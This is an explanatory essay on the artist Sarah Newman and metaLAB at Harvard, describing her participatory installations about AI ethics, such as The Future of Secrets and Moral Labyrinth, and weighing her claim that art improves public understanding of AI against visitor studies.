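# Sarah Newman on art as a way for the public to understand AI ethics

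## Who is Sarah Newman, and what does she say art can do?

Sarah Newman is an artist, researcher and teacher whose art is about how people live with computers and artificial intelligence (AI). She works at metaLAB, a small research group and studio for the arts, humanities and technology at Harvard University, and teaches about AI in education at Western Norway University. Many of her works are participatory installations, which occupy a space and are incomplete until visitors do something there, such as typing a sentence, walking a path or answering a question. She argues that the ethical questions AI raises concern everyone, and that art can bring them to people left out of the expert debate.

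### From photographs to installations

Newman grew up in Miami, in a household without video games or cable television. In an interview for Friends of Friends' *Working at the intersection of art and research*, she recalled spending two days a week during primary school at a second, unconventional school, where pupils did algebra without guidance and made up scientific theories. She thinks the school taught her not to separate science from art. At 17 she won a national award for her photographs. She then studied philosophy at Washington University in St. Louis and earned a master's degree in imaging arts at the Rochester Institute of Technology.

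Photography stayed Newman's main medium for years. An early biography, Digitally Connected's *Sarah Newman*, describes her as a San Francisco photographer interested in trees, bubbles and love who was already a fellow at metaLAB. In 2017, re:publica's *Sarah Newman*, her speaker page for a Berlin festival, still put photography first. A year later, Digital Cultures' *metaLAB (at) Harvard*, for a conference in Warsaw, put installation art first instead.

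Newman's work had changed before her biographies reflected it. In autumn 2016, she and the designer Jessica Yurkofsky brought *TRUST (the presence of secrets)* to the Museum of Fine Arts in Boston for four overnight exhibitions, according to MIT Open Documentary Lab's *Last Week at ODL*. The work grew out of a question about what happens to all our email in the long run. Newman had asked people whether they would like to read their great-grandparents' emails, and then whether they would let their great-grandchildren read theirs. The two answers often did not match. In a 2018 SXSW interview, *Art Exhibit Ponders the Destiny of Our Online Musings*, she said she was using the future as "a foil to think about the present".

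### metaLAB and the AI+Art project

The cultural historian Jeffrey Schnapp founded metaLAB in 2011, when he came to Harvard after ten years of running a similar laboratory at Stanford. It belongs to the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, a Harvard research centre, and since 2022 it has had a partner at the Freie Universität in Berlin. Members make software, exhibitions, library furniture and occasionally beer from invasive plants. Schnapp told two student journalists, Cannon and McDougall, in *An Interdisciplinary Tangle*, that he thinks of it as "more of an experimental platform" than a centre for digital humanities. Yurkofsky added that because the group is so small, its projects depend partly on who is there at the time. This matters for reading metaLAB's statements about AI because Newman led its work on AI for several years.

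Newman told Friends of Friends that she at first had "imposter syndrome" in a place she found "techie" and "super intellectual", and that things went better once she stopped trying to match it. The experience fits her later argument, because she had been an outsider in a technical conversation herself.

The safest description of Sarah Newman at the end of 2026 is researcher at metaLAB (at) Harvard, director of the AI Pedagogy Project, and assistant professor of education in Norway. She founded the AI Pedagogy Project, a free resource for teachers, and co-founded the Data Nutrition Project, a nonprofit that works on transparency about data. Sources differ on her title at metaLAB. She was a "creative researcher" in 2017 and 2018, a senior researcher by mid-2019, and director of art and education by 2020. The Harvard Gazette's *Do you have a guilty AI secret?* (July 2026) still gives that last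 title, as did AAC&U's *Sarah Newman*, a profile from an American association of colleges and universities, in September 2026. But metaLAB (at) Harvard's *Sarah Newman* listed her as "Researcher" in November 2026, and it is probably the best guide because metaLAB is the employer. "Director of art and education" was right for several years, and the other two sources may be out of date. Berkman Klein Center's *Sarah Newman* gave her other posts in November as "Director, AI Pedagogy Project; Assistant Professor, Western Norway University".

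Newman has led the AI+Art project since it began in May 2017. That year, Berkman Klein's Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, which also involved the MIT Media Lab, started to study the spread of autonomous systems through society. metaLAB developed its art "in dialogue with" that initiative, which suggests that metaLAB worked alongside it rather than within it. Money also came from elsewhere, including a Harvard provost's fund, several MIT arts grants and the US Embassy in Vienna. Both efforts were concerned with the public's understanding of AI. Berkman Klein Center's *Ethics and Governance of AI* asks early on how to narrow the gap in knowledge between AI "experts" (the quotation marks are the centre's) and the people who use AI or feel its effects.

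By December 2020 the project's artists had made 18 installations and exhibited them 55 times in 12 countries, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Imagine a world in which AI is in your home, at work* (2020). Those numbers are respectable for a small group, but they don't measure whether the exhibitions led anyone to think about AI, which is much harder to count. Most of the installations were by people other than Newman: the data visualiser Kim Albrecht, the writer Matthew Battles and the humorist Jonny Sun.

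### What she claims

Newman argues that because AI will affect everybody, far more people should be included in the conversation about it. Much of that conversation is technical, and some of it is, in her word, "elitist". In her view, an artwork lets people approach a question about AI through a feeling, a joke or a moment of discomfort, without first learning how the technology works.

Newman is fairly modest about what art can do. She told the Harvard Gazette in 2020 that art "taps into different sensibilities and possibly insights". She was claiming that people engage differently with AI when they come to it through art, and that they might learn something they could not have learned otherwise.

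Newman makes two separate demands. The first is to include professionals from other fields. In the same interview, she called it "borderline dangerous" to hold the debate without historians, philosophers, ethicists and artists. A government could seat one of each on an advisory panel without bringing the general public any closer to the discussion. The second demand is to include the public itself. It is clearest in metaLAB (at) Harvard's *AI + Art*, a catalogue of the project's first two years that Newman signed as project lead in June 2019, where the first of three stated aims includes reaching "broad (and new) public audiences". An installation in a library or on a bicycle path serves this second demand, while her workshops and fellowships with scholars and technologists go more towards the first.

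Newman mostly takes it as given that the public should be involved, because people have a stake in what will change their lives. Jonathan Zittrain, the law professor who directed Berkman Klein in 2020, gave more of the political reasoning when he spoke to the Harvard Gazette. He said that AI moves decisions away from people and towards machines and those who program them. He also said that private companies, which guard their business secrets, do much of the leading work, whereas governments and universities developed the early internet largely in the open. If that is right, outsiders are less likely to find out what is going on ordinarily, and someone has to make an effort to include them.

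Newman hopes AI will bring better diagnosis and treatment in medicine, less wasted food and more efficient use of clean energy, and she told Friends of Friends that the systems must be "responsibly developed and carefully regulated". Someone who shares all of her optimism could still want the public involved in decisions about AI, because somebody has to decide what counts as responsible.

### Art about AI and art made with AI

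People usually take "AI art" to mean pictures, music or text that an AI system has produced. The poet Sasha Stiles, for example, uses AI as part of how she makes her work. She trained a chatbot on her manuscripts, and her poems now rewrite themselves, according to Harvard Magazine's *For This Poet, AI Is a Writing Partner* (2026).

metaLAB set out to do something else. In the 2019 catalogue the group distinguished its approach from "algorithmic paintings" and the like: it would use art as a means to explore AI. Newman's *Moral Labyrinth*, a walkable maze whose paths consist of written questions, shows how far apart the two can be. One version was spray chalk on a path in Somerville, Massachusetts. It needed no AI whatsoever.

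Newman's argument depends on the difference between art made by AI and art about AI. Someone looking at a machine-made picture will naturally ask whether it is good, whether it is really art, or what the machine will be able to do next year. These are fine questions, but a person can consider them without wondering who decides what the machine is for, and an artwork about AI can start with that question.

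The line between art made with AI and art about AI is not always clear, even in metaLAB's own catalogue. For *Earth Measurer*, Battles used machine learning (software that finds patterns in data) to invent names for moths and butterflies that nobody has yet described. *The Laughing Room*, by Sun and the artist Hannah Davis, is a mock sitcom set where an algorithm trained on recordings of stand-up comedians listens to visitors and plays a laugh track when it rates a remark as funny. *The Laughing Room* could not exist without AI, but it is plainly also about AI, because visitors' attention goes to the algorithm's judgement and the odd experience of performing for it.

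Art made with AI can also be about AI. In *Experience two artists' perspectives on philosophy, science, and AI*, a post on Google's company blog, Salway (2026) presents new works by Xin Liu and Eunjo Lee, who used Google tools such as the video generator Veo to explore philosophy and neural networks. metaLAB's wording would group these works with the algorithmic paintings, though given their subject they might not belong there. A better test is probably whether a work is meant to give its audience something to ask about AI, whatever tools the artist used. That test can handle mixed cases like these, and Newman's argument needs the distinction to be drawn this way.

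### Terms and dates

Value alignment is the problem of making an AI system act on the values people want it to have. Newman is more interested in the people involved, though engineers can treat it as a problem about machines. *Navigating the Moral Labyrinth*, metaLAB (at) Harvard's announcement of a talk she gave at the Harvard Kennedy School, says the difficulty is that the humans who must put values into powerful systems are themselves "inconsistent and imperfect moral agents". This inconsistency raises the question of whether a machine should learn from what people say they value or from what they do.

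Projection means attributing intention or intelligence to a system whose workings one does not understand. Newman began to talk about it after watching some visitors to her secrets installations make up reasons for a choice the computer had made at random. Her explanation is that humans "make meaning from the world," even when they are dealing with a machine.

Bias is a systematic skew in an AI system's results, often caused by its training data or the social inequality behind those data. For instance, a hiring system trained on a company's past decisions can learn the company's prejudices. AI literacy is knowing enough about how AI works, and where it fails, to use it, judge it and take part in decisions about it. Taking part in decisions is the part closest to Newman's central claim. People can be skilled at using a chatbot and still have no say in where their school or hospital installs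 one.

The main dates in her work come from metaLAB's exhibition lists, Berkman Klein's pages and the press:

- 2016: *TRUST (the presence of secrets)*, Boston
- 2017: *The Presence of Secrets*, Berlin; *Nobody's Listening*, Rome and Harvard; *Secrets (My Inner Voice Is a Robot)*, MIT; start of the AI+Art project
- 2018: *Moral Labyrinth*, Berlin, Linz, London and Somerville; *The Future of Secrets*, Austin and Warsaw
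- 2019: *Moral Labyrinth*, Miami, and its website; *The Future of Secrets*, Northeastern University
- 2020: online workshop for a new *Moral Labyrinth*
- About 2021: *The Future of Secrets*, Munich
- 2022: *How the Light Gets In*, Kansas
- 2023: AI Pedagogy Project
- 2026: AI secrets box

Few of these works are hers alone. Yurkofsky and the data scientist Rachel Kalmar share credit with her for *The Future of Secrets*, and Newman says the idea for the AI secrets box came from Olivia Tai, her former research assistant.

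### How far the record shows her own view

Newman has given a fair number of interviews, and they are the best evidence of her opinions. They were friendly, though, and the interviewers had little reason to press her on weak points and mostly did not. The *Harvard Gazette* is the university's own news outlet, and the Friends of Friends interview accompanied a Mercedes-Benz campaign that was about to exhibit *The Future of Secrets* in Munich.

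The 2019 catalogue is less direct evidence of Newman's own views. She signed its overview, so she presumably agreed with it, but the "we" in it refers to a team. The overview is also partly a request for money, and she closed it by saying that the group was "keen to find support". Its description of the public response as "enthusiastic" is the organisers' impression of their own events. Unsigned pages such as metaLAB (at) Harvard's *AI + Art at metaLAB*, which describes the ethics of AI as "of concern for all of society", show the group's position, though Newman's interviews suggest that she shares it.

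Her biographies are useful mainly for posts and dates. The AAC&U and metaLAB profiles share whole sentences, so they count as one source. The student journalists and the MIT laboratory were more independent of her, but they also relied largely on Newman and her colleagues to explain what the works were for. The journalists did visit her studio, an unheated basement full of stencils.

Second-hand summaries of Newman's views need the most care. In July 2026 the Gazette quoted Tai as saying that people's conversations get less productive the more they shame each other. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) mistakenly attributed the remark to Newman in its summary of the article. She may well agree with Tai.

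## How do her installations put ethical questions to visitors?

Visitors to Newman's two main installations do something simple and are then left to wonder about it. In *The Future of Secrets* they tell a computer something private. In *Moral Labyrinth* they follow a path made of questions, many of them about what people want from machines or might owe them. The ethical questions come from what visitors do and how they feel about having done it, and neither work teaches them how AI operates.

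### A stranger's secret in return

*The Future of Secrets* grew out of the survey about great-grandparents' and great-grandchildren's emails. Newman also asked people how they felt about the past and whether they wanted to know more about their ancestry. She told Friends of Friends that the contrast in the answers was "stark", though she gave no figures. According to MIT Open Documentary Lab, when she presented the Boston version at MIT, she started by handing the audience a survey about what happens to our messages after we die.

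The work's central exchange takes about a minute. At the Berlin festival in 2017, according to re:publica's *The Presence of Secrets* (2017), a visitor typed a secret and pressed "enter", and a printer immediately produced somebody else's, which the visitor could keep. Meanwhile, a program added the new secret to the database that supplied later visitors. Someone who wanted their own secret back would have only a stranger's, while theirs could be printed for a later visitor. metaLAB (at) Harvard's *The Future of Secrets* compares this with email, where in most cases we "cannot locate or retract" what we have sent.

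The artists changed the room from place to place. In Austin, Texas, in 2018 they blacked out a hotel room almost completely, SXSW reported. They projected old secrets on one wall and, on another, the code that turns text into computerised speech. Through headphones, visitors heard the computerised voices repeat or whisper secrets. Those who stayed long enough might hear their own, but they could not get it back. In Boston the printers sometimes produced surveillance photographs that showed people at the keyboards as anonymous silhouettes. For metaLAB (at) Harvard's *Nobody's Listening*, shown at the Harvard Art Museums in August 2017, the voices came from overhead and sometimes overlapped, and the secret a visitor heard could have belonged to the person standing next to them. Screens showed faces from the museum's photographs.

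Cannon and McDougall described a version in which visitors to a glass elevator at the MIT Media Lab wrote a secret on paper instead of typing it. They dropped the paper into an old wooden box, where a sensor triggered a recorded voice reading another secret. Newman used the box again in 2026 to collect secrets about AI use.

The Boston photographs gave people a creepy feeling, but Newman was surprised by how much joy she saw. Visitors to the Boston exhibitions typed 1,400 secrets, many of them about sex, love, depression or loneliness. She said Austin had the "highest ratio of actual secrets", as opposed to entries about having had pizza for lunch. She told Friends of Friends that people find it a relief to let go of something anonymously. She also thinks that reading strangers' secrets and then looking round a full room "softens the way we perceive strangers".

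Part of her explanation is that people don't expect a machine to judge them. She mentioned studies in which some veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder were more comfortable talking to a digital therapist than to a human one. But other people were also going to read what visitors wrote in her installation. The work is at its cleverest here, because it lets visitors feel alone with a computer, and within seconds the slip of paper in their hand shows them that they have human readers too.

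The pleasure complicates the warning. An anonymous secret on a receipt can't easily hurt the person who typed it, but an email archive could, because it has names in it. Visitors get a good sense of what it is like to lose control of their words, but little of how that might harm them.

### Who should control old messages?

Newman herself concluded from the project that people should have more say over their data. She told SXSW that people signing up for an email service should be able to decide what happens to their messages later, for example by setting an expiry date or giving particular people the right to read them. She worries that we are leaving behind a great deal of unsorted and possibly inaccurate material that portrays us in ways we might not choose. With advice from the Berkman Klein Center, the team had also looked into who owns a person's emails after death, and found that the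 law left this uncertain.

Newman expects change to come from public demand, and she thinks people won't demand it until they have seen AI's effects. An artwork can help by letting them feel one of those effects early.

The expiry date is the weaker of her two proposals. People in her survey wanted to read their great-grandparents' emails, but if everyone had set an expiry date, there would be nothing for descendants to read. Rights of access handle this conflict better, since someone could leave some letters to the family and delete the rest. However, most private correspondence has at least two owners, and neither setting would reach the copies in other people's inboxes.

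### Seeing a mind in a random draw

Newman noticed "really quickly" that visitors were making up explanations for the secret they had received. Some wanted to know how the computer had found out about another secret, one they had thought of typing but hadn't. At that stage, the computer was picking secrets from the database at random. This observation is behind her interest in projection.

A later change to the work complicates her account somewhat. Newman told Friends of Friends that a newer algorithm sometimes prints a secret related to the one the visitor has typed and sometimes an unrelated one, so a visitor who suspects a connection in that version may be right. She didn't say when the change came, and even in Berlin in 2017 two extra printers elsewhere in the building occasionally produced text related to people's secrets. The best support for her account comes from the following year,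 when Berkman Klein Center's *Where did this computer come from?* (2018), a note about an interview with her in the Polish magazine *Dwutygodnik*, still described the secret that visitors received as random. The note's title mistranslates the Polish headline, which means something closer to "How did this computer know?" That same month she gave a talk in Warsaw that covered "psychological projection", according to Digital Cultures' *Understanding Ourselves and AI through Art* (2018). So she was probably telling the story while the main printer still chose secrets at random.

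Chance alone would have produced many matches for visitors to explain. In a hypothetical case, 1,400 visitors each type one secret and receive a random one on a printed slip. The total comes from Boston, but the percentages here are invented. Love accounts for 20% of the secrets, sex for 15%, depression for 15% and loneliness for 10%, and the remaining 40% are too varied to match anything. The chance that a visitor's typed and printed secrets are both about love is 0.20 × 0.20, or 4%. Adding the equivalent figures for the other three themes gives 9.5%, or 133 visitors whose slip has the same theme as what they typed.

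The visitors in Newman's story used a looser standard, because they compared the slip with a secret they had only thought about. Suppose everyone has three secrets in mind, with unrelated themes, and types one of them. The chance that the slip and at least one of the three secrets are both about love is then 0.20 × (1 − 0.80³), or 9.8%. Across all four themes the total is about 24%, or roughly 337 visitors. If only one in ten of those matches felt uncanny, 34 people would still have a story to tell about a computer that knew what they were thinking.

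Newman's explanation is believable, but her evidence is anecdotal. Visitors had a reason to tell her when they saw a connection, but not when they got something irrelevant, and she reports no count of either group. Some of those who asked how it knew may have been joking. The installation's silhouettes and its publicity about what "logic or intelligence" might be behind the screen also encouraged suspicion, so visitors might have been readier to see a mind there than at a cash machine.

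An experiment could randomly assign visitors to a computer that picks secrets at random or one that matches them by topic, without telling visitors which, and then ask them all whether the secret seemed chosen for them. The share of the first group who said yes would measure how often people see a choice where there is none. Even a high share would not apply directly to today's chatbots, because a chatbot does respond to what its user types. A user who senses a connection is right that there is one, and can be wrong only about what produces it.

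### A path made of questions

In *Moral Labyrinth*, visitors walk between lines of the artist's own words on the floor. The installation measures five metres by five, according to *Moral Labyrinth*, Newman and Fjeld's page for a robotics law conference in Miami. Visitors can't get lost in it, because a single path goes to the centre and back out. Newman told the Berkman Klein Center that she liked this form because people finish where they started, after considering some philosophical questions along the way.

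The first version of the labyrinth, in Berlin in early 2018, was a set of tall red panels on a wall, and visitors could not walk through it. Newman later made the text out of vinyl, chalk and baking powder. For the Miami conference, she and her collaborators broke a miniature labyrinth into pieces and gave them to attendees to invite them to talk to each other.

Some of the questions are silly on purpose. Cannon and McDougall found "Would you rather be a bug or a baby?" in her basement, near "Is a tree moral?" Another question is whether people trust the calculator on their phone. Nearly everyone does because it has always been right, even though hardly anyone could say how it works. Someone who notices this might then ask whether a good record is enough reason to trust a system that screens job applicants, where it is much harder to tell what being right would mean.

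Visitors to the Ars Electronica festival in Linz in September 2018 faced a harsher question: "Would you take a robot as a slave?" It is easy to say no, but harder to explain how a robot slave differs from a dishwasher. Not all the questions are neutral. The Miami page includes "How will we know when a machine becomes sentient?", where "when" implies that one will.

Newman describes the form as Socratic dialogue, with playful questions that have "more serious corollaries" in technology. She also told two student journalists, "You're not supposed to answer," which is hard to reconcile with that description. In Plato's dialogues, Socrates needs an answer so that he can show it conflicts with something else the speaker believes. Visitors who read a question chalked on the floor get no such follow-up. Newman has wider reasons for liking open questions, but in this respect the installation is less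 Socratic than she suggests.

The laptop beside the floor in Linz asked visitors a question, chose further questions based on their answers, and finally printed a question or an image for them to keep, according to metaLAB (at) Harvard's *Error* (2018). metaLAB's stated purpose was to reveal the conflicting values people hold. The laptop seems much better suited to that than the floor because it responded to each visitor's answers.

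At least one visitor responded as Newman hoped. Nicoleta Tudor, from Romania, said that walking the labyrinth had put her in a position to question her own values, according to Harvard Gazette's *'Error' brings opportunity to metaLAB*. The American ambassador called it a "transcendent experience", but his embassy had supported the exhibition.

Newman has also let other people write the questions, which matters because so much depends on which ones are chosen. In June 2019 she ran a workshop with the designer Mindy Seu and the artist Jie Qi at RightsCon, a human rights and technology conference in Tunis. According to Berkman Klein Center's *Your Guide to BKC @ RightsCon 2019* (2019), the plan was to discuss morality across cultures, have participants write questions in as many languages as possible, and turn them into labyrinths to take home. The team then put the results on a website where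 anyone could submit a moral question, anonymously or by name, according to Berkman Klein Center's *Berkman Klein team launches Moral Labyrinth website* (2019). In 2020 participants in an online workshop wrote questions for a new version. People at a human rights conference are likely to catch assumptions that one artist in Massachusetts would miss, though they don't represent the public as a whole.

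### What we say or what we do

The questions rest on the argument that, as machines become able to act on their own, people will have to give them values of some kind. But people disagree about values, across cultures and between individuals, and one person may hold values that conflict. People also fail to live up to their stated values. So metaLAB (at) Harvard's *Moral Labyrinth* asks whether machines should "learn from what we say or what we do". The Harvard Gazette (2020) described one of its questions as whether humans are really the best role model for a robot.

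Human Insights Lab's *The Paradox of Privacy*, an exhibition programme, cites a 2001 study by HP Labs, the computer company's research arm, in which participants said they were concerned about their privacy and then gave it up for very little. A woman might likewise tell the AI assistant on her phone that privacy matters more to her than convenience, then let 19 of the 20 apps that ask over the next month see her location. Should the assistant give the next app access?

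An assistant that had learned from her words would refuse, and her taxi app might no longer be able to locate her. One that had learned from her behaviour would agree, probably every time. Behaviour has some value as evidence, since it is easy to say that one cares about privacy. But 19 taps on a screen may only show that she was in a hurry or that the "allow" button was bigger, and an assistant that took them for her values would keep repeating choices she had made in haste.

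The machine could also show the person the conflict and ask what she wants now that she has seen it. *Moral Labyrinth* is meant to do roughly this for its visitors, which is the most useful idea to take from the work. It may be enough for one person, but when two people have thought carefully and still disagree, asking them again won't help. Somebody has to decide whose view the machine will follow or how to compromise.

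Newman's argument covers only part of value alignment. The RightsCon guide defines the problem as getting the goals built into a system, "or the secondary goals they subsequently form", to match the values of the society it serves. This requires both choosing the values and making a machine keep to them. Human inconsistency makes the values hard to choose, but even people who agreed about everything would still have to make the machine keep to them. In a 2019 talk at the Harvard Kennedy School, Newman recommended humility and collaboration, according to metaLAB (at) Harvard. Both are sensible when choosing values, but neither gives an engineer a way to check that a system has learned them.

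Developers have had to choose in the meantime. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a long constitution for its Claude models, which describes the character and values it wants them to have and explains most of them. The constitution contains a few absolute rules, but the company mostly prefers to train judgement. Claude models use the text to produce training examples and to rank possible answers by how well they fit it. In Newman's terms, this teaches the machine a considered version of what people say, although a model also learns from a vast amount of human writing, which records much of what people do. This answers her question in practice but doesn't settle the disagreement, because one company wrote the document. A trained model can also fall short of its constitution, so the machine may show a gap between saying and doing too.

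### Building a question out of shiny things

Newman's "Shiny Objects" workshops require more participation than her installations. Participants make a quick physical model of a question about AI. An early session at the Berkman Klein Center lasted three hours on a Saturday in July, probably in 2017. It required no experience, only "curiosity, willingness to experiment, and an open mind", according to metaLAB (at) Harvard's *AI Art & Design Workshop*. metaLAB (at) Harvard's *AI, Big Ideas, & Shiny Objects* (2019) announced two sessions in one day at South by Southwest in Austin in March 2019, led by Newman, Yurkofsky and Alexandra Dolan-Mescal.

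metaLAB (at) Harvard's *Workshops* describes the method's two steps. Participants first settle on a clear and provocative question, and do exercises that challenge their assumptions and sharpen the question. Then they get unexpected materials and build something that expresses the question or suggests a response. In *Shiny Objects*, Rosenthal (2018) gives two of the questions from a session that year: what it means to be human if most of our interactions are with non-human intelligences, and what it means to interact with a dead person through their "digital personality".

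metaLAB gives a long list of reasons for using physical materials. They make abstract ideas concrete, it says, and help people find new metaphors and notice assumptions they hadn't stated. The first reason is the most convincing. Imagine a group modelling the digital dead person out of foil and string. In conversation they could talk for an hour about memory and grief. With the foil in front of them they have to decide whether the figure can start a conversation or only reply, and who holds the string that switches it off. Those are ethical decisions, and a company selling such a product would have to make them too.

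The proposal for the Austin workshop, SXSW's *AI, Big Ideas, & Shiny Objects* (2019), was bolder. It promises that everyone can contribute to the conversation about AI, and adds that outsiders often "get it most right". The first claim is reasonable if the conversation is about what AI should be for. The second would need examples, and the proposal gives none. metaLAB calls feedback on the workshops "immensely positive", though this is the organisers' own account. It also says that students often go on to use their models in scholarly or artistic work.

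The method doesn't depend on AI. In April 2020, while Harvard's students were away from campus because of the pandemic, metaLAB ran an online version for Mathias Risse's course on economic justice. The students built their models from whatever they could find where they were quarantined and presented them to each other in class later that week.

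## Why does she put questions before answers, and does the argument hold?

Newman designs her installations and workshops to leave people with a question instead of a conclusion. She gives her reasons in a catalogue and a few interviews. Together, these reasons form an argument, but some of its steps are much stronger than others.

### Three aims

In the 2019 catalogue that Newman signed, metaLAB (at) Harvard said that one of the three aims of its art about AI was to open up the experts' debate. The group wanted to bring the humanities and social sciences into discussions of AI, and to help a public that hears those discussions "at a remove" form opinions and join in.

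Another aim was to show people their own habits of mind, including the kind of projection Newman saw in her visitors. metaLAB argued that these habits also affect how people develop and use AI, and lead to "overreach or misuse".

The remaining aim concerned AI research itself. Artists can raise questions that researchers overlook, and they can spend a long time on one question, which metaLAB thought was difficult in "publish-heavy" academic fields.

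By 2020 Newman sounded more urgent. "We're in a time when asking questions is of paramount importance," she told the Harvard Gazette. She wanted historians, philosophers, ethicists and artists "at the table" but didn't spell out what each would bring. Most of their contributions are easy to guess. A historian might know what became of earlier schemes for scoring people, and a philosopher would ask what makes a score fair. The artist's contribution is less obvious. A short answer appears in the blurb for her 2018 talk in Warsaw, on the Digital Cultures website: "Art is good at asking questions."

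### The argument, step by step

Her case comes down to something like this:

1. AI affects everyone, so everyone has a stake in the debate about it.
2. Experts hold most of that debate among themselves.
3. Art makes people feel freer to ask questions.
4. Some questions are worth thinking about even when nobody can answer them.
5. So art about AI improves the public's understanding of it.

Few people would deny that AI affects everyone, but people don't always need a say in what affects them. Newman compared AI to electricity, which was dangerous until someone realised that you couldn't string bare wires everywhere. The comparison slightly weakens her argument. Electricity affected everyone too, yet engineers could write most of the wiring rules without a public debate because everyone wanted to avoid electrocution. The public needs a say when people want different things. Suppose a hospital's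 software shortens the average wait but makes some patients wait longer. Knowing how the software works isn't enough to decide whether that is acceptable. AI raises many questions like this, and Newman's first step holds for them.

The claim that experts keep the debate to themselves was truer in 2019 than it is now. Since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, people have argued about AI at work and at home. Control over AI has changed much less, and companies and governments still make most of the decisions. An installation that gets people talking does less to change who decides than it did to address the lack of public discussion in 2017.

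Newman's argument depends mostly on the idea that art makes people freer to ask questions, and the support for it is thin. Even the wording comes from a Gazette reporter, who paraphrased Newman as saying that people exploring an artwork feel freer to ask questions that come from a feeling or an assumption. This is plausible, since nobody expects a visitor to an installation to know the right terms. Her best example is the 2020 online workshop, which filled up and drew people from several countries. Their questions covered topics including public health and social justice. But people who sign up to write moral questions probably had some already. Galleries can also intimidate people, and someone who finds the technical debate elitist may feel the same about installation art.

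Whether it helps to leave a question unanswered depends on the question. A person who spends a week wondering whether a robot could ever be owed anything may well end up with a more considered view. But the question of whether a printer picks secrets at random has an answer, and Newman knew it. Here her liking for open questions works against metaLAB's aim of showing people their own habits of mind. Visitors to the early secrets installations who thought the computer had guessed what they were thinking were displaying the habit the group wanted to reveal. Unless somebody told them that the draw was random, they went home without noticing their mistake.

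### What "understanding" could mean

Whether Newman's conclusion follows depends on what counts as understanding. It could mean knowing facts, such as what goes into a training dataset, reflecting on values, or taking part in decisions. A person can easily have one of these without the others. Someone may know exactly how face recognition works without ever having wondered whether the police should use it, and someone who has thought hard about that question may still have no say in the decision.

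Scholars of science communication draw a related contrast between filling gaps in people's knowledge and holding a dialogue with them. On the gap-filling view, often called the deficit model, the public misjudges a science because it lacks information, and experts should supply it. In a dialogue, the public can also tell experts things, such as what it fears or what it would give up for a benefit. Sommer and Klöckner (2019), in *Does activist art have the capacity to raise awareness in audiences?*, observed that most climate campaigns had followed the deficit model, assuming that people only need to learn about the risks to start acting. They cited several researchers who doubt that facts alone change behaviour.

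metaLAB's catalogue has a foot in both camps. Its promise to "educate" the public is about filling a gap, while its hope that people will join the conversation is closer to dialogue. Newman's own installations lean towards dialogue, except that the other party is missing. Someone who walks *Moral Labyrinth* reads the artist's questions and perhaps talks them over with a friend, but no engineer or official hears what they think. It is easy to miss this because participatory art and public participation share a word. Typing a secret into a laptop gives nobody a say in how email companies store messages.

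Her argument is therefore most convincing about reflection on values. When the subject is facts, visitors also need answers, because an open question can leave their errors uncorrected. Newman's defenders could reply that a habit of asking questions lasts, whereas facts about AI go out of date, as most of what people learned in 2018 about the limits of chatbots has. That is a good reply, and her later teaching resources do explain facts. But false beliefs also affect which questions people think of. Someone who believes that a chatbot looks up every reply in a database will want to know who wrote the entries, and may never ask what text the company trained it on.

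### What studies of visitors have found

metaLAB has mostly counted its own activity. By mid-2019 the group reported 10 projects, more than 45 exhibitions in 11 countries, over 50 public talks, and nine workshops and courses. By December 2020, when its exhibitions had reached 55, the lectures had passed 60 and there had been 12 workshops and courses. None of these figures counts visitors or what they learned.

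Other researchers have done little to fill the gap. In *Designing and Evaluating Museum Exhibit Prototypes to Foster Middle Schoolers’ AI Literacy*, Darabipourshiraz, Rollins and colleagues (2026) found only a few earlier studies of how visitors learn from AI exhibits. They built three exhibits for children aged 10 to 14 and tested them in a science and technology museum, using interviews and video. At one, children made pizzas and sandwiches out of toy ingredients, pressed a "Train" button, and watched the computer sort new pictures based on their six examples. The team concluded that creative activity made the children more interested in AI and that physical interaction helped them learn about it.

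This is encouraging for Newman's hands-on workshops. However, the designers started from written learning objectives, one of which was that a dataset's examples affect what the AI decides. The children got to ask what would happen if they put in odd examples, and then the exhibit showed them.

The closest test of AI-themed art on a general audience found no significant effect. For *Illuminating Perspectives*, a master's thesis at the University of Groningen, Remie (2024) surveyed visitors to the Amsterdam Light Festival in the winter of 2023–24, when more than twenty light works dealt with AI and technology. Of 782 participants, 168 completed the questionnaire both before and after their visit. Neither their acceptance and fear of AI nor their emotions about it changed significantly.

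That is weak evidence against the idea that art about AI changes minds by itself, because fewer than a quarter of the participants finished and Remie had no comparison group of people who stayed away. Remie also tested whether the festival made people more positive about AI, which Newman never promised it would. A visitor who became more positive about AI in medicine and more worried about surveillance could have scored the same as before, though Newman would presumably have been pleased with that change.

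Because there is so little research on AI, the best numbers come from art about climate change. Sommer and Klöckner had 874 people each fill out one questionnaire at 37 artworks in Paris during the UN climate summit of December 2015. They grouped the works by the average emotions viewers reported, then compared how much each group had made people think.

The Paris results are awkward for Newman, because works that offered solutions made people reflect more than participatory works did. Every participatory work fell into a group the researchers named "the comforting utopia", which left people happy and hopeful but scored lowest on reflection. The group that scored highest, "the awesome solution", had only three works, which stood out by offering solutions. One was a carpet of flowers made from reused material.

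Neither finding applies neatly to AI. Painting one's vision of the future, as visitors did at one of the Paris works, is bound to be more cheerful than reading a stranger's secret and realising that someone will read yours. Climate change also has remedies that an artist can show, whereas nobody has a comparable remedy for the question of whose values a machine should follow. With 15 to 38 respondents per work, the study can suggest patterns but not settle much. Even so, it gives reason to doubt the assumption that taking part makes people think.

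*Visual art inspired by climate change* (Klöckner and Sommer, 2021), a later analysis of the same survey, gives her argument more support. It used 883 responses and found that people who reflected more on a work also supported climate policies more. The link was stronger among people who cared less about the environment in the first place. If something similar were true of AI, art might do most for the people least interested in AI, whom Newman wants to reach. But the researchers warned that their data can't establish causes. People who already favoured climate policies may have found more to think about in the art.

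*Climate change communication, adaptation, and mitigation through the arts* (Moula, Natsi and colleagues, October 2026) reviewed 16 studies, including the two from Paris. It found that audiences prefer art that gently prompts reflection to art that lectures them, which supports Newman's approach. But it also found that the most effective programmes combined emotion with the knowledge people need to act, and an installation made only of questions does not provide that knowledge.

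One of the projects they reviewed comes closer to what she hopes for. At a ten-day environmental art event, members of coastal communities used photographs to express their views on rising seas. Afterwards, 56% of respondents said the project had made them more aware of climate change, but 91% said they understood other people's views better. These figures are self-reported, but they suggest that art of this kind may do more to help people understand each other's views than to teach them about the subject.

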